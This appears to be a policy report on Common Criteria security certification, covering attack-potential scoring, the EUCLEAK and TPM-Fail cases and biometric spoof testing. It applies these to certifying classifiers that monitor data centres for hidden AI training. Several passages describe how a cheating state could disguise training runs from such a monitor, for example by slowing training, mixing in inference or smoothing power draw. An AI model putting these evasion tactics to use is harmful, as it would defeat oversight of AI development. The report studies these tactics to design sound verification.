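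Both attacks soon needed fewer signatures. The attack in *Minerva* (Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2020) needed only 2,100 from the smartcard, and the paper's methods cut the number for the TPM-Fail data from about 40,000 to 900. Replacing each key after 10,000 signatures, as STMicroelectronics advised, would have stopped the original TPM-Fail attack but not the improved one.

A brief search found no public account of how ANSSI dealt with the certificates after TPM-Fail and Minerva. The certification bodies' response to EUCLEAK is better documented.

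### EUCLEAK and the 80 evaluations

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted a signature key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a security key for logging in to websites. He works for NinjaLab, a small French company that tests secure chips. The project took two years, with long breaks. He could not choose the keys inside a YubiKey, so he first studied a smartcard that had a similar Infineon chip and accepted his own programs and keys. The card was cheap and on open sale, which made it a "sibling product" under ENISA's rules.

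An attacker who has opened the device needs a few minutes of measurements and then about 24 hours of computing. Roche expects that more engineering could reduce the computing to under an hour. The basic equipment, including a computer, cost about 10,000 euros. He also used an oscilloscope that added about 30,000 euros, but he is confident that a cheaper one would have been enough. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes work that the security company NCC Group began in late 2024 to reproduce the attack.

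Roche estimates that the chips and the vulnerable part of their library passed about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 between 2010 and 2024. The certificates listed in his appendix add up to 83, with 27 maintenance updates, which supports his estimate. BSI, the German certification body, issued one of the certificates at EAL6, which includes AVA_VAN.5 (BSI, 2017).

However, the certificates fall under 35 entries, many of which are renewals for the same chip, so they do not represent 80 independent examinations of 80 designs. Roche extracted keys from two products and found strong signs of the same weakness in two others from newer chip families. He concluded that the remaining products were vulnerable because they use the same library, and Infineon neither clearly confirmed nor denied his conclusion. Some products with Infineon chips are safe. BSI announced in September 2024 that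 the German identity card is not vulnerable, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

Roche informed Infineon, BSI and ANSSI on 19 April 2024, and met ANSSI in June and BSI in July to discuss the details. Infineon had a working patch by 26 July. BSI then issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with updated software. It told heise online that it was still analysing other products based on Infineon chips and that it had shared information through the disclosure process of SOG-IS, a group of European certification authorities. Most chips in the field cannot receive the patch and will remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

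### Counting flaws across certificates

These four cases do not show how often certified products have flaws. Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure this using the records of 5,356 certificates (1,631 active and 3,725 archived) from the Common Criteria portal. Their software, sec-certs, converted the certificates' documents to text and compared each product's name, maker and version with the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly reported flaws. Two of the researchers checked 100 matched certificates by hand and judged 89% of the matches correct. An earlier study matched products to flaws manually and covered only certificates at EAL4 or above with additions, about 40% of the total at the time.

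The software linked 362 certificates, or about 7%, to a total of 3,114 vulnerabilities. The true share could be much higher, because only 684 certificates matched any product in the database. More than half of those 684 had at least one vulnerability, but this probably overstates the true share, since a product is more likely to be in the database if somebody has reported a flaw in it.

About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date. The other 41% were already public, but evaluators did not necessarily overlook them. The developer may have patched the product before the evaluation, or the flaw may be in a part of the product outside the target of evaluation. The software cannot distinguish these cases from oversights.

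Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether stricter requirements go with fewer or less severe flaws. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 if two quantities are unrelated and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. They measured severity as the average of the flaws' scores on a standard industry scale.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with severity |
|---|---|---|
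| EAL as a whole | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |

Products with a higher AVA_VAN level had almost as many known flaws as the others, but the flaws were less severe on average. The paper calls the relationship with severity strong, although correlations of this size usually count as weak to moderate. Configuration management, the developer's tracking of versions and documents, correlates with severity as closely as the vulnerability analysis does, so it is hard to credit the attack testing itself for the less severe flaws. Careful developers may choose stricter certification, or the stricter levels may be more common for simpler types of product.

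The figures also leave out smartcards, which include many of the products certified at AVA_VAN.5. The researchers found only two distinct vulnerabilities in this category: ROCA, linked to 16 certificates, and a 2021 attack on Google's Titan security key, linked to seven. They say this is because the smartcard industry does not use the database as its main channel for reporting flaws. The evidence for the highest attacker level therefore consists mostly of individual cases such as the four above.

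### What the record leaves out

A product can have a serious flaw for years while its certificate is valid, and one flaw can affect many certificates. Sec-certs found 119 certificates that refer to the 16 it had linked directly to ROCA. Chip buyers build certified components into their own certified products, so a mistake in one evaluation spreads to others.

A record of later attacks cannot show how many attacks certification prevented. If a laboratory finds a weakness and the developer repairs it before certification, nothing appears in a vulnerability database, and laboratories usually keep their results confidential. A fair comparison would also require researchers to attack similar uncertified chips with equal effort. *TPM-FAIL* predicts that other types of secure hardware will have similar flaws because most have never been tested externally, but it does not measure this.

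The number of published flaws also depends on how many people look for them. Researchers at Masaryk University took part in discovering both ROCA and Minerva, and NinjaLab published the attacks on the Titan key and the YubiKey. With fewer such teams, fewer flaws would be on record, but the products would be no safer.

A certificate may also exclude the part of the product that an attacker would try first. Janovsky and colleagues cite a network camera whose certification report states that "Attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices" to its local network. The evaluators therefore probably never tested the network interface.

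### The reply that a rating covers known attacks

Defenders of certification can reply that a rating covers only the attacks known when the laboratory evaluated the product. cryptovision, which makes certified smartcard software, states on its policy page, *Product Security*, that certification attests security "at time of evaluation". Similarly, a statement about ROCA in Flaherty's *Infineon responds to encryption chip vulnerability* attributes the attack to "new advanced mathematical methods".

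ROCA is the best case for this reply, because no evaluator in 2012 could have used a method that researchers had not yet developed. But the weak keys had a recognisable pattern, which the tools on CRoCS's *ROCA* page can detect from a public key. An evaluator who had examined the keys' statistics might have noticed a problem, even without knowing how to exploit it.

The reply does not work for Minerva, because the toolbox's security target stated that the fast functions lacked protection. Whoever checked the finished card needed to find out which set of functions it used. The card also had a FIPS 140 certificate, but Feisty Duck's *Elliptic Curve Implementations Vulnerable to Minerva Timing Attack* explains that this scheme did not require the laboratory to test resistance to such attacks.

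TPM-Fail is even harder to excuse because, according to *TPM-FAIL*, the chip's certification was meant to cover this kind of attack. The researchers' website, reposted by inks as *TPM—Fail TPM meets Timing and Lattice Attacks* (2019), states that rigorous testing "may miss attacks that have explicitly been checked for".

EUCLEAK falls between these cases. Roche believes he was the first to attack this algorithm in this way, and he quotes a 2020 paper that still treated it as safe. But cryptographers had known since 2001 that even small leaks at this stage of a signature can expose the key. Roche's first clue was a visible variation in how long the chip took.

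An AVA_VAN.5 rating is also meant to show that a product resists attackers with High attack potential, who can invent their own methods as well as use known ones. The effort Roche reports can be scored roughly on ENISA's current table. Even with generous ratings, developing the attack earns about 16 points (6 for time, 5 for expertise, 3 for equipment and 2 for recognising the substitute card) and repeating it earns 12 (4 each for time, expertise and equipment). The total of 28 is below the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires. An evaluator in 2010 might have scored some factors higher, but the estimate suggests that the attack was within reach of attackers the certified products were supposed to resist.

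### Expiry, vulnerability handling and reassessment

Certificates for chips in Europe now come under the EU's Common Criteria scheme, EUCC. ANSSI's *Certificat EUCC-3090-2026-64* (2026) certifies a newer STMicroelectronics TPM at AVA_VAN.5 and cites Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482 as its legal basis. A TPM family related to the one in the TPM-Fail case also has an EUCC certificate at AVA_VAN.5, according to sec-certs' *ST33TPHF2XSPI & ST33TPHF2XI2C*. The European system has three ways to deal with ageing ratings.

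The first is that certificates expire. A Common Criteria certificate typically lasts five years, according to cryptovision, which provides security updates for at least that long unless the certificate is withdrawn. A developer who wants a new certificate then needs another evaluation under the rating rules in force at that time, and an unchanged chip can score lower than it did before.

Vulnerability handling applies when somebody reports a flaw before the certificate expires. ENISA's public register gives a contact address for each certificate holder and has a field for a web page with more security information, as the entry for the 2026 TPM shows (ENISA's *ST33KTPM2XSPI & ST33KTPM2X* (2026)). After EUCLEAK, BSI explained that manufacturers who use certified components inform their own customers if necessary. Some products can be updated, while owners of others have to manage the remaining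 risk. Estonia's experience with ROCA shows what can go wrong when warnings have to pass through several companies.

In a reassessment, the certification body considers a product again after a change or a new attack, as BSI did with the three Infineon TPMs. Common Criteria also allows maintenance updates for minor changes, without a full new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such updates for products in which a vulnerability had appeared after certification. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to ensure that the feature stayed switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several dismissed a flaw as outside the target of evaluation and gave the reasons only in a confidential report.

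These measures work better after a flaw has become public than before. Under one entry in Roche's list, an Infineon chip family received seven certificates between 2015 and 2024, and the chip version in the YubiKey received five between 2014 and 2022. None of these evaluations led to a repair. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the same laboratory usually does the original and later evaluations, and the developer pays, which gives the laboratory an incentive to let products pass. They recommend publishing at least some of the tests so that others can repeat them. *TPM-FAIL* proposes continuously updating the evaluation process as new attacks appear.

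A classifier's certificate should state its expiry date and the disguises the laboratory tried, and a new disguise should trigger a reassessment. But the treaty body could not rely on outsiders to report new disguises. Researchers exposed the flaws in certified chips because they could buy the products and wanted to publish. Few of them would have access to a monitored data centre, and a host state that discovered a disguise would have strong reason to keep it secret. The treaty body would have to employ its own teams to attack the classifier for as long as the certificate was valid. Unlike the owners of vulnerable chips, it could replace the software without replacing the hardware. If it had stored the earlier telemetry, it could also run the new version on past workloads to look for training runs that the old one had missed.

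## Whether laboratories and governments accept each other's ratings

A treaty body that employed teams to attack a classifier would probably recruit them from the parties' own laboratories. One party's experts might then score a disguise at 18 points while another party's experts score the same disguise at 26. On the CEM's scale, 18 means the classifier fails AVA_VAN.4, while 26 means it meets AVA_VAN.5. Common Criteria laboratories face the same problem with ordinary products, and governments accept each other's certificates only within limits.

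### Points as expert judgements

Each factor in the CEM's table is an ordinal scale, so its levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. An expert is more skilled than a proficient attacker, who is more skilled than a layman, but nobody has measured whether the two gaps are equal. Adding the points treats one point as the same amount of effort in every row.

Two tables can put all the levels in the same order and still differ on which of two attacks is harder. The CEM's general table and ENISA's smartcard table differ on this hypothetical pair, both of which need only public information and a few copies of the product. In the slow attack, a proficient person with ordinary equipment works for three and a half months, after which anyone can repeat the attack in minutes by following a script. In the quick attack, an expert with specialised equipment needs only a few days, but each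 repetition takes an expert several hours with similar equipment.

| Attack | CEM score | Strongest attacker resisted (CEM) | Smartcard score | Strongest attacker resisted (smartcard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 13 + 3 = 16 | Enhanced-Basic | 8 + 2 = 10 | none |
| Quick | 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 | Basic | 10 + 11 = 21 | Enhanced-Basic |

The smartcard table ranks the quick attack higher because it scores the effort of repetition separately. Either order can be reasonable, depending on whether the buyer fears one break-in or thousands. A treaty would need its own table for classifiers, and the parties would care about the weights. A party that planned to cheat would want its own method of disguise to score highly, because the classifier could then pass despite being vulnerable to it.

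Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, examined how far a score depends on assumptions unrelated to the product. They rated four hardware attacks on car computers without special countermeasures, using the CEM-derived points table in ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's security standard. They varied their assumptions about whether somebody had already published an attack on that family of components, and whether the attacker owned the car or had to remove the part from someone else's car unnoticed.

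Three of the four attacks changed category. An attack that disrupts a start-up or update check with an electromagnetic pulse received ratings in all four categories, from the easiest to the hardest. Prior publication changed the score by up to 16 points, and the attacker's access changed it by up to 10. The two middle categories are only 6 and 5 points wide.

The car table exaggerates the effect because its points for time jump from 4 for up to a month to 17 for up to six months, while the CEM has several steps in between. The smartcard version reduces the effect by scoring identification and exploitation separately. Treaty parties could settle the question of access in advance, since the host state owns the chips and can experiment on them for as long as it likes. Publication would be harder to handle, because nobody can predict when a paper will describe a way to disguise a workload.

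Breier and Hou also cite Schröder and Breier, who studied machine-learning models in automated driving and concluded that a single value cannot express the effort of attacking such a model. Workload classifiers are usually machine-learning models too, so this objection would apply to them even if everyone agreed on the points for attacks on chip cards.

### What counts as public knowledge

Laboratories differ on what information counts as public when they score an attacker's knowledge. In *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, presented at the 2009 Common Criteria conference, Ruiz Gualda questioned the rule that excuses evaluators at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 from knowing conference papers and university theses. Attackers can read both, whatever level the developer has chosen.

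A laboratory also relies on what its own staff have learned. Evaluators who master a new technique apply it to later products, so two laboratories with different histories may search for different weaknesses. Ruiz Gualda contrasted laboratories, which have limited resources and uneven expertise, with attackers who have experts and no such limits. He concluded that evaluators have to keep up with public knowledge and that their scores should match attacks outside the laboratory.

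He expected laboratories to do better than attackers when customers use a product in a restricted environment, because outsiders lack access and inside knowledge. He thought laboratories would struggle to compete where attackers have free access. In a monitored data centre the positions are reversed, because the host state is inside and the inspectors are outside.

An AI training method familiar to engineers at several companies in one country may be unknown to a laboratory in another. If disguising a workload depends on that method, one laboratory may score the knowledge as public and the other as restricted or sensitive, a difference of 3 or 7 points in the CEM's table.

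### Attacks in several parts and attacks that spread

GlobalPlatform's attack experts have listed the places where the smartcard method fits badly. The group's chair, O'Donoghue (2026), writes in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that people apply the method to products it was never intended for because few other accepted methods exist. Many of the group's own products are trusted execution environments, which are protected areas inside the processor of a phone or other device.

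Smartcards often share a secret key, so one broken card can compromise a whole class of cards. A trusted execution environment usually has its own key, so an attacker who extracts it has broken only one device. The serious danger is an attack that can then be repeated easily on many other devices. The smartcard table addresses repetition, but its factor for the number of samples mainly reflects physical attacks that destroy cards, and O'Donoghue considers that factor largely irrelevant to attacks over a network.

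O'Donoghue also notes that the method barely considers attacks with several parts. His example is a published attack that combined four vulnerabilities, each of which scores only 6 to 8 points for identification. He gives no total for the combined attack, but adding the four scores gives 24 to 32 points. Rating the whole chain as one project, in which a single expert works for a month or two with standard equipment, gives 11 (5 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment). Even without points for exploitation, these totals range from no resistance to resistance against High attackers.

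A disguised training run could easily have several parts as well. An operator might slow the training, mix it with genuine inference and smooth the power draw, and each change might fail to fool the classifier without the others. The disguise would also be easy to copy to every machine of the same type, because it is mostly software.

### Experiments on agreement between raters

A few searches found no published comparison in which several evaluation laboratories rated the same attack with Common Criteria's points. The available evidence comes from interviews and from experiments with other scoring systems.

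In interviews for *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), people who worked with Common Criteria acknowledged differences between practice in the United States and in Europe. The researchers concluded that private laboratories seem to struggle to apply the standard consistently, and warned that developers may look for lenient evaluators if ratings are inconsistent. Interviewees who worked with DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, were much more positive about agreement between evaluators. The researchers suspect that evaluators agree more when they can examine the implementation itself instead of a developer's informal arguments.

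Slides from the 2012 smartcard research conference CARDIS also list consistency between national schemes, laboratories and individual evaluations as a general challenge that grows as more countries issue certificates.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of published flaws, has been tested more directly. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), researchers asked CVSS users to score widespread types of vulnerability. The participants did not score any of the cases consistently, and in a follow-up, individual evaluators did not even agree with their own earlier answers. Personal characteristics explained little of the variation, so choosing different evaluators might not have helped much.

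A more recent experiment had a better result. For *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, one rater scored a set of threats, and eight independent participants from universities and industry then scored a selection of them. After practising on two examples, the participants answered 21 defined questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated the severity band from the answers. The participants reproduced the original band in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%).

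The two experiments differ in several ways, so their results do not contradict each other. Practice examples, a fixed description of the system and broad bands probably all helped the eight participants agree, and a treaty body could use the same measures. But the participants did not have to estimate how many weeks an attack would take an expert, the estimate for which Common Criteria evaluators rely most on judgement.

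Neither experiment covered the search for attacks. Two laboratories could assign identical points to every known attack and still rate a product differently because one found an attack that the other missed. Laboratories can also agree on a rating that is wrong, as the roughly 80 evaluations before EUCLEAK show. Treaty parties could test both scoring and searching before they negotiate any certificate. They would give several laboratories the same written descriptions of disguises to score and, separately, the same classifier to attack, then compare both sets of results.

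### Shared examples and documented calculations

The smartcard industry has dealt with inconsistent ratings by having a group of all the interested organisations maintain one table. Merle, who was technical manager of the laboratory at the French research institute CEA-Leti, describes the group in *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*. Its members are chip and card makers, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers, and its aims include comparable results. The group worked through many examples to check the ratings of standard attacks and to provide "landmarks" for rating new ones.

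The group also revised the table as evaluators gained experience, adding the level for multiple experts and the factor for open samples and removing a three-month limit on the attacker's time. The 2013 version of the smartcard document that ENISA now maintains credits government agencies from France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. A separate subgroup contributes to the metrics for "hardware devices with security boxes", such as payment terminals. ENISA (2025) publishes those metrics, and laboratories must follow them under the European scheme.

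Members of such a committee can share attack descriptions because they all want to keep criminals out. O'Donoghue's group requires a non-disclosure agreement and limits each organisation to two participants. Under a treaty, the potential attackers would belong to the committee. Each host state could learn from a detailed catalogue of rated disguises which ones the inspectors already knew, and then look for others.

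Even so, experts from politically distant countries have worked together on attack methods. PSA Certified (2022), a commercial certification scheme for chips in connected devices, issued a document on these methods. Its listed authors include the Chinese research institute CAICT, the British chip designer Arm, a Japanese laboratory and several European ones. These organizations were cooperating on products that their members wanted to sell, and none of them had to treat another's government as the attacker.

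If no catalogue of attack methods exists, a laboratory can at least publish its calculation. In *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025) describe how the laboratory of Poland's National Institute of Telecommunications (NIT) did so for software that authorises remote electronic signatures. The relevant European profile required AVA_VAN.5 but included no method for designing tests at that level, and they found no commonly recognised source of attack methods for software. They therefore used factors from a French scheme for quick software evaluations.

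Their example is a test that sent fake signing requests to the software. They gave it 7 points for more than a month of work, 8 for multiple experts, 11 for critical knowledge because the evaluators had reviewed the source code, 1 for easy access and 2 for specialised software. The total of 29 is above the 25 points that mark an attacker beyond High. They checked the result against CVSS, where the attack's complexity was also "high", and concluded that their method was correct and verifiable.

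Publishing the calculation lets others see what the score depends on. Without the points for knowledge, the total would be 18, so the rating depends heavily on whether an attacker could have found the weakness without the source code, perhaps by working longer. Comparing the score with CVSS adds little assurance, because the CVSS complexity measure has only two values and cannot distinguish an 18-point attack from a 29-point one.

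*Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* (2026), by Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, proposes a way to rate attack potential with less judgement. It endorses an earlier criticism that the CEM's vulnerability analysis is "too generic, abstract and subjective". The proposed method would calculate the attack potential of a published flaw automatically from its CVSS score. This would save time when new flaws appear in certified products, but it would carry over any inconsistency in the CVSS scores and could not rate a workload disguise that nobody had published.

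### Fixed-time evaluation

Another way to make evaluations comparable is to fix the time and work they take, as in the European standard EN 17640, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022). The operator of a certification scheme first assesses the risks in its field and assigns an expected attacker to each assurance level, then selects the evaluation tasks and sets parameters such as the number of days for each. The standard also specifies the skills evaluators need. It is meant to reduce the burden on manufacturers, who often have to produce extra documents for Common Criteria.

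The results of a fixed-length test are easier to compare than attack-potential scores. Two laboratories that each spend 30 days on a classifier have at least made the same effort, and a certificate could state that a team with certain skills found no way to disguise a workload from the classifier in that time. A treaty body could check the team's hours and qualifications even if it distrusted the laboratory's opinions.

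A note in the standard warns that a fixed-time scheme is unlikely to be able to address Moderate and High attackers, because evaluators would probably need detailed documentation to match them. The standard still covers the EU's "high" assurance level and requires penetration testing for it, but it warns that the EU's assurance terms do not mean the same thing as its own terms for attackers. A 30-day test also gives little evidence about a disguise that takes six months to develop, unless evaluators can extrapolate from partial results.

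### Prescribed tests or open-ended attack

The most far-reaching remedy is to decide the tests in advance. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), a guide to the latest edition of Common Criteria, distinguishes two approaches. In the attack-based approach, which European smartcard laboratories follow, evaluators study the product, form hypotheses about its flaws and devise their own tests. In the specification-based approach, a protection profile lists the requirements and the tests, and evaluators run those tests without designing any penetration tests of their own.

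The United States has chosen the specification-based approach. Its scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), evaluates commercial products against protection profiles with prescribed tests instead of awarding EALs. International groups of experts from governments, industry and laboratories write "collaborative" protection profiles for the same purpose.

According to the Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement*, these profiles are meant to raise the general security of commercial products without badly affecting their price or delaying their release. The committee expected standardised tests to produce "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective" results. Developers know in advance what they have to pass, and buyers gain control because, according to ISO/IEC, the supplier must follow a test plan that the buyer has defined or approved.

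Supporters of the attack-based approach argue that a fixed list becomes outdated. ISO/IEC recommends this approach where customers need evaluators to respond quickly to new attacks, even though the developer then cannot anticipate every test. Evaluators can adapt their tests to the product's programming language, weaknesses they notice and recent research. Eurosmart (2019), the European smartcard industry's association, similarly argues that accredited experts with full access to the design and source code can concentrate penetration testing on realistic attacks, and that this analysis must be tailored to each evaluation and "cannot (yet) be automated". By 2026, O'Donoghue was listing AI agents as a new topic in estimating how long an exploit takes to build, so less of the work may now require experts.

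Advocates of the attack-based approach also claim that its results are repeatable, because evaluators share the CEM's concepts and each national scheme ensures that its laboratories work in similar ways. The interviews and the CARDIS slides give reason to doubt that results are repeatable, at least between countries.

If a workload classifier were tested against a fixed list of disguises, rival parties could each reproduce the result exactly. But the result would not measure the classifier's resistance to a cheater, who would read the list and use a disguise that was not on it. The developer could also tune the classifier to the listed disguises without making it better at detecting others. An open-ended attack measures that resistance better, but the result depends on who carries it out.

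A treaty could combine prescribed tests, which would set a minimum that either side could check, with a subsequent search by laboratories for further disguises. Any disguise that worked could be added to the prescribed tests for the next evaluation, so the tests would go out of date more slowly.

### What governments recognise

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) is an agreement among governments to accept each other's certificates. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025), it had 36 participants in August 2025. As of March 2023, 18 participants issued certificates, and the others only accepted them.

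The current terms of the CCRA date from September 2014. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, participants recognise certificates that strictly follow a collaborative protection profile, and other certificates up to EAL2, with or without an added requirement on how the developer fixes flaws. EAL2 includes AVA_VAN.2, so without an agreed profile, governments accept each other's vulnerability analysis only for Basic attackers. For example, if a German certificate without such a profile states AVA_VAN.5, the other participants need to recognise it only up to EAL2.

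The previous arrangement, from 2000, went up to EAL4. The CARDIS slides, written while governments were discussing the change, call it a "retreat to EAL2" for most product types except smartcards and payment terminals. They link this to a realisation that EAL4 might not mean the same for a smartcard as for a larger product. The Vision Statement ties recognition to the level that all participants can achieve under the shared profiles.

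European governments go further among themselves, but mainly in a few fields. Certificates under the EU scheme, EUCC, are valid in every member state, according to *IT Evaluation & Assessment* by the laboratory operator atsec. The "substantial" level covers AVA_VAN.1 and 2, and the "high" level covers AVA_VAN.3 to 5. Laboratories need accreditation for either level, and for "high" a national authority must also authorise them. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec describe separate requirements at the "high" level for two technical domains, smartcards and security boxes, in which laboratories must show they can carry out demanding attacks.

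Europe's experience suggests that governments accept each other's ratings of resistance to strong attackers when a small group of laboratories uses the same rating table and examples to evaluate one type of product. Even then, recognition has stopped at political boundaries. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec reported in 2025 that EUCC and the national schemes outside Europe did not recognise each other's certificates, although about half of all Common Criteria certificates came from outside Europe.

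China has adopted the Common Criteria standard, ISO/IEC 15408, as GB/T 18336, and its own bodies evaluate products and issue certificates under it. But China does not take part in the recognition arrangement, so a Chinese laboratory and a German one can follow the same criteria even though neither government has agreed to accept the other's results. For an agreement on AI that included both the United States and China, a common rating method would be easier to arrange than mutual acceptance of ratings.

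### Who could certify for rival parties

Other parties can check a successful disguise without trusting the laboratory that found it. The laboratory can hand over the modified training code, and they can run it on the same chips to see whether the classifier raises an alarm. If they have agreed on a threshold, they may still disagree about how many points the attack should get, but not about whether it succeeds. A laboratory's report that it found nothing cannot be checked this way. The laboratory may have searched badly, or found a disguise and kept it secret.

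If the same classifier monitors both sides, a party that finds a disguise may prefer to keep it for its own use. If each side's data centres have a different classifier, a party has good reason to report weaknesses in the one that watches its rival. Separate classifiers would therefore give the laboratories a motive to search honestly, but they would cost more and might make the two sides' ratings harder to compare.

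A joint laboratory would have experts from all the parties use one table, one set of examples and the same equipment. This resembles the smartcard committee and would probably produce the most consistent scores. It would also show each side how the other searches for disguises. Staff from a potential cheater would see the classifier's internals, making that party a white-box attacker. Disputes would be difficult to resolve because Common Criteria leaves the final decision to a certification body above the laboratory, and two rival states would have no such body unless they created one.

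With parallel national ratings, each party's laboratory would evaluate the classifier separately, and the treaty would count the lowest score supported by a demonstrated disguise. ENISA uses a similar rule when evaluators rate an attack with and without special samples. No party would need to believe another's claim to have found nothing, because its own laboratory would have searched too. However, a party that wanted to block a certificate or demand more intrusive inspections could abuse the rule by describing a difficult disguise as easy. Its claim about the effort would need checking, for example by having another team repeat the attack from the script and time it. That would test the exploitation score fairly well but would barely test the identification score.

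A neutral certifier could settle such disputes. It would maintain the table, assign the points and issue the certificate, while the parties' laboratories would supply the disguises. A suitable certifier might be hard to find. Most governments with experience of Common Criteria certification have close ties to the United States, so its rivals might not consider them neutral. Some have also given up the work. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because it considered product evaluation less and less relevant to cybersecurity and saw little demand from developers, according to Common Criteria's announcement. New Zealand gave up its issuing role in 2021.

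Building a new laboratory also takes years. NIT's laboratory opened in 2019, gained accreditation in 2021 and had its information security certified in 2023. In 2025 it was still working to prove its ability in one of the two European technical domains, even though those domains already have catalogues of attacks. A neutral laboratory for workload classifiers would start without a catalogue and would need enough of the monitored chips to run realistic training jobs.

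Having a neutral body assign the points while rival laboratories search for disguises would avoid the worst weaknesses of the other two arrangements. The parties would have to reveal to each other only the disguises they chose to submit, not their search methods. The neutral body would need few experts at first, because judging a documented attack takes less skill than inventing one. However, it could not find out about a disguise that a party discovered but chose not to submit.

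## How spoof detection in biometric devices is certified

A fingerprint reader that has to reject fake fingers is the closest working precedent for a certified workload classifier. Both turn measurements into a label, sometimes wrongly, and an opponent can prepare what the sensor measures. Laboratories test such readers, along with face, iris and voice recognition, against attackers of graded strength. The industry's term for fooling a sensor with a fake finger, a printed photo or a mask is "presentation attack".

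### Earlier ratings for mechanisms that fail by chance

Before Common Criteria, European evaluators used the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (ITSEC, 1991), which required sponsors to claim a minimum "strength of mechanisms" of basic, medium or high for their product. According to Reid and Looi's *Making Sense of Smart Card Security Certifications* (2000), evaluators had to judge whether each critical mechanism could withstand a direct attack on its underlying principle, such as guessing a PIN, and whether attackers with a matching level of expertise, opportunity and resources could find a way around it. A high rating meant that a successful attack was "beyond normal practicality".

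A PIN's resistance to guessing follows from its design alone. A thief with three tries at a random four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. Nobody can calculate how well a fingerprint reader will detect fake fingers, because nobody can list all the possible fakes.

Even for smartcards, the rating depended on how evaluators counted time. ITSEC's guidance included the time to perform an attack but not the time to study the product. Reid and Looi cite the finding that attackers often spend a long time reverse-engineering one card and can then break others of the same type in seconds. The card rated basic if evaluators treated the reverse engineering as study, but could rate high if they treated it as part of the attack. The smartcard method avoids this problem by scoring identification and exploitation separately.

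Reid and Looi also surveyed certificates for bank cards. All five ITSEC certificates had a high strength claim but a narrow scope. Two left out the chip. Two others covered the card only until the factory had tested the chip, before any customer received it. The fifth covered a few specific functions, such as memory encryption.

Common Criteria version 2 split the old rating into "strength of function", which covered direct attacks, and a vulnerability analysis, which stated whether the product resisted attackers of low, moderate or high attack potential. Version 3.1 dropped strength of function. According to Common Criteria's *Transition Guide Summary of changes in the CC/CEM from v2.3 to v3.1*, protection profiles and security targets no longer made a separate claim about it, and evaluators were to consider the resistance of security functions under AVA_VAN instead. Developers and certification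 bodies had found version 2 too complicated.

The change put direct and indirect attacks under one grade, but it did not settle how to treat a mechanism whose failure rate evaluators can only measure. It is unclear, for example, whether a fake finger that works once in twenty tries counts as a weakness. ISO, the international standards body, has since written separate rules for biometric products.

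### Species of fakes and their error rates

ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023) sets out the testing method. Laboratories group fakes into species, each made up of all the fakes that testers make by one recipe from different people's fingers, faces or eyes. For example, gelatine fingerprints cast from the same kind of mould belong to one species even though their ridge patterns differ.

Laboratories calculate the error rate separately for each species. The rate for the spoof detector alone is the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER):

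APCER of a species = fakes of that species classified as genuine ÷ fakes of that species presented

The rate for the whole device is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR). It can be lower, because a fake that passes as a real finger may still not match the owner's fingerprint:

IAPAR of a species = fakes of that species accepted as the owner ÷ fakes of that species presented

For each level of attacker, the laboratory then takes the most successful species:

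IAPAR at attack potential L = the highest IAPAR among the species within level L

APCER is constructed the same way. ISO gives an example with ten species to show why an average would mislead. One system detects every fake of nine species and none of the tenth, or 90% overall. Another detects 85% of the fakes of every species. ISO considers the 90% system worse for security, because an attacker who learns of the tenth species can defeat it every time. The 90% system would be better only if something prevented attackers from using that species.

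A detector could achieve an IAPAR of 0% by rejecting everybody, including genuine users. ISO therefore also defines a relative rate, which adds the IAPAR to the false reject rate, the share of genuine attempts that the device refuses. A system that refused everybody would have a relative rate of 100%. ID R&D, a company that sells software for detecting fake faces, gives the example of a system that accepts 3 of 1,000 impostors (0.3%) and refuses 425 of 10,000 genuine users (4.25%), for a relative rate of 4.55%.

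### Levels and pass limits in the FIDO scheme

The most detailed public pass limits come from the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for logging in without a password. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers two certification programmes, one for the biometric components of devices such as phones and security keys, and another for software that compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document.

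FIDO sorts attacks into three levels, using factors borrowed from Common Criteria plus the difficulty of obtaining the victim's fingerprint or face.

| Level | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Examples for face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to a day | layman | standard | printed photo, photo on a phone screen, simple deepfake from one photo |
| B | up to a week | proficient | standard or specialised | video of the victim, paper mask, simple deepfake from several images |
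| C | more than a week | one or more experts | specialised or bespoke | silicone mask, 3D-printed face, sophisticated deepfake |

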